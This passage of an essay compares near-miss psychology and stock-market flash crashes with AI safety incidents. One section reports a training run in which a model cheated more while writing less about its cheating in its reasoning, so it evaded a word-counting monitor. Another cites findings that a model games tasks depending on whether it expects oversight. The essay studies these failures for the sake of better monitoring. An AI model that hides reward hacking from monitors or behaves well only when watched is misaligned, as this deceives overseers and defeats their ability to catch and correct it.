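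In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it seemed, but usually too little to justify taking more risk. Suppose a maneuver has failed 40 times in 100 attempts, and the next three succeed. The estimated risk falls from 40% to 38.8% (40 ÷ 103), which should hardly change anyone's decision. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. Telling them the correct odds would therefore not be enough to make them more cautious.

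The effect also appeared for natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for the general public and for people with a special interest in risk. A Newswise summary, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, describes the second group as professional risk experts. In a second study, near misses still made people less willing to evacuate when the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage.

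How people describe a near miss can reverse the effect. The three researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which seem to show that the system withstood a threat, from "vulnerable" ones, which seem to show that it nearly failed. They explain in an article on PreventionWeb that nearly every near miss can be read either way. According to the abstract of their 2012 paper, which the security expert Schneier reproduces in his post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

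The AI Security Institute's account of its July incident reports no real-world harm but several narrow escapes. A minister who reads only about the lack of harm will probably feel reassured. In mini flash crashes, the price data itself looked reassuring, because a price that falls and recovers within a second makes it look as if the market can correct itself.

Most of these experiments are limited because they asked what people would do in an imagined situation, where a wrong choice has no real consequences. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an economic experiment in which near-losses affected supply and demand for insurance when participants were uncertain about one another's behavior, but did not change how individuals valued it on their own. The bias may depend on the setting more than the hurricane studies suggest.

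Hindsight can also make near misses seem more predictive than they are. Tinsley has since argued that most man-made disasters follow near misses that organizations failed to learn from, partly because of bad leadership and partly because of basic psychology. Even if that is true, near misses may be poor predictors. If an airline has a thousand near misses for every crash, nearly every crash and nearly every safe flight will follow a near miss.

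### When a remedy removes the signal

People can miss a warning by misreading it, or by fixing a problem in a way that makes the problem harder to see. Google reported an example of the second in October 2026, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* and in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less. Google says, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training. Meanwhile, signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheating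 that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Combining these figures shows how misleading the text had become. If the features track actual cheating, every 100 shortcuts at the start correspond to 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

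A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though cheating rose by a quarter and cheating left unmentioned in the model's output quadrupled. Cheating that was mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so the descriptions of it must have used fewer or milder words.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk about cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. OpenAI researchers had described the same danger in March 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

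In the stock market, canceling trades came closer to this than halting trading did, because it removed a crash from some of the records people consult and left the order book as thin as before. But the exchange had already published the trade, so it remained in the raw data feed, where a firm like Nanex could still find it. Exchanges also weren't training anyone to hide crashes.

The first trading halts, by contrast, drew attention to single-stock crashes through public notices. The later system of price bands is more ambiguous because it produces fewer notices to count but also prevents the bad trades. Unlike the drop in suspicious words in Google's run, a drop in halts under this system partly reflects less harm.

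Fewer halts still don't prove that order books had become deeper, because the bands limit how far a price can fall but add no buyers. Checking whether the weakness remains requires a measure that the remedy doesn't affect, for example, in stocks, the number of shares available near the best price. In Google's case, it was the solutions themselves, which still contained the cheating after mentions of it had disappeared from the reasoning. Developers who change how they train a model's reasoning should keep at least one such measure and not use it in training.

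### Objections to the comparison

Stock prices recover and exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can cancel a death or recall a stolen model. This is a serious difference, even though most mini flash crashes did not fully reverse within 100 trades. Irreversibility changes how much evidence one should demand before acting. A precaution is worth its cost C when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the failure it would prevent and L is the loss. For a precaution that costs $1 million, a loss of $10 million justifies it only if p is above 10%, while a loss of $10 billion justifies it at 0.01%. Regulators could afford to introduce circuit breakers after the Flash Crash because almost everyone recovered from it. With some AI failures there may be no afterwards. The formula has a weakness of its own, though. If L is large enough, it will support almost any precaution against almost any incident,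 so it can't replace asking whether the incident has anything to do with the loss.

A different objection is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas an order book does not respond to being watched. Experiments in *Why do models task game*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, found that how readily DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on what it believes about oversight and its grader's ability. A clean test record may therefore mean only that the model expected to be caught, a problem that mini flash crash data do not have.

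The objection weakens reassuring test results the most. A model that misbehaves in a test might do so because it thinks nothing is real, which makes the misconduct harder to interpret, but the test still shows that the model can misbehave. The objection applies least to failures in ordinary use, such as a deleted customer database. This is a reason to give logs from real use more weight, even when test transcripts outnumber them, but outsiders can rarely see those logs.

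Trading programs are also narrow. They can only send and cancel orders, so a list of their failures covers most of what they could do wrong. An AI agent can write code, send emails and spend money, and a thousand harmless failures of one kind reveal little about the others. This limits what anyone should infer from a long record without disasters. Even with precise records of very simple actions, researchers still disagreed after more than a decade about whether large orders, thin order books or many programs trading at once caused the crashes. With AI agents, the records are worse and the range of possible causes is far wider.

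Finally, treating every small fault as an alarm causes problems. The students in Baltimore County faced armed police because a detector mistook a chip bag for a gun. Such errors are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. If a detector wrongly flags one person in a million and only one in ten million is carrying a gun, it will produce about ten false alerts for every real one, even if it never misses a gun. If developers stopped work after every odd transcript, they would soon learn to ignore their monitors or define oddness more narrowly.

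How disruptive an alarm is depends on the response it triggers. Stopping the sale of a model is expensive, but rereading a transcript, rerunning a task with a different number of agents, or asking a company for its denominator takes little effort. At the school, someone first looked at the footage, which took two minutes and gave the right answer. A minor incident can justify a check like that long before it justifies a response like sending patrol cars.
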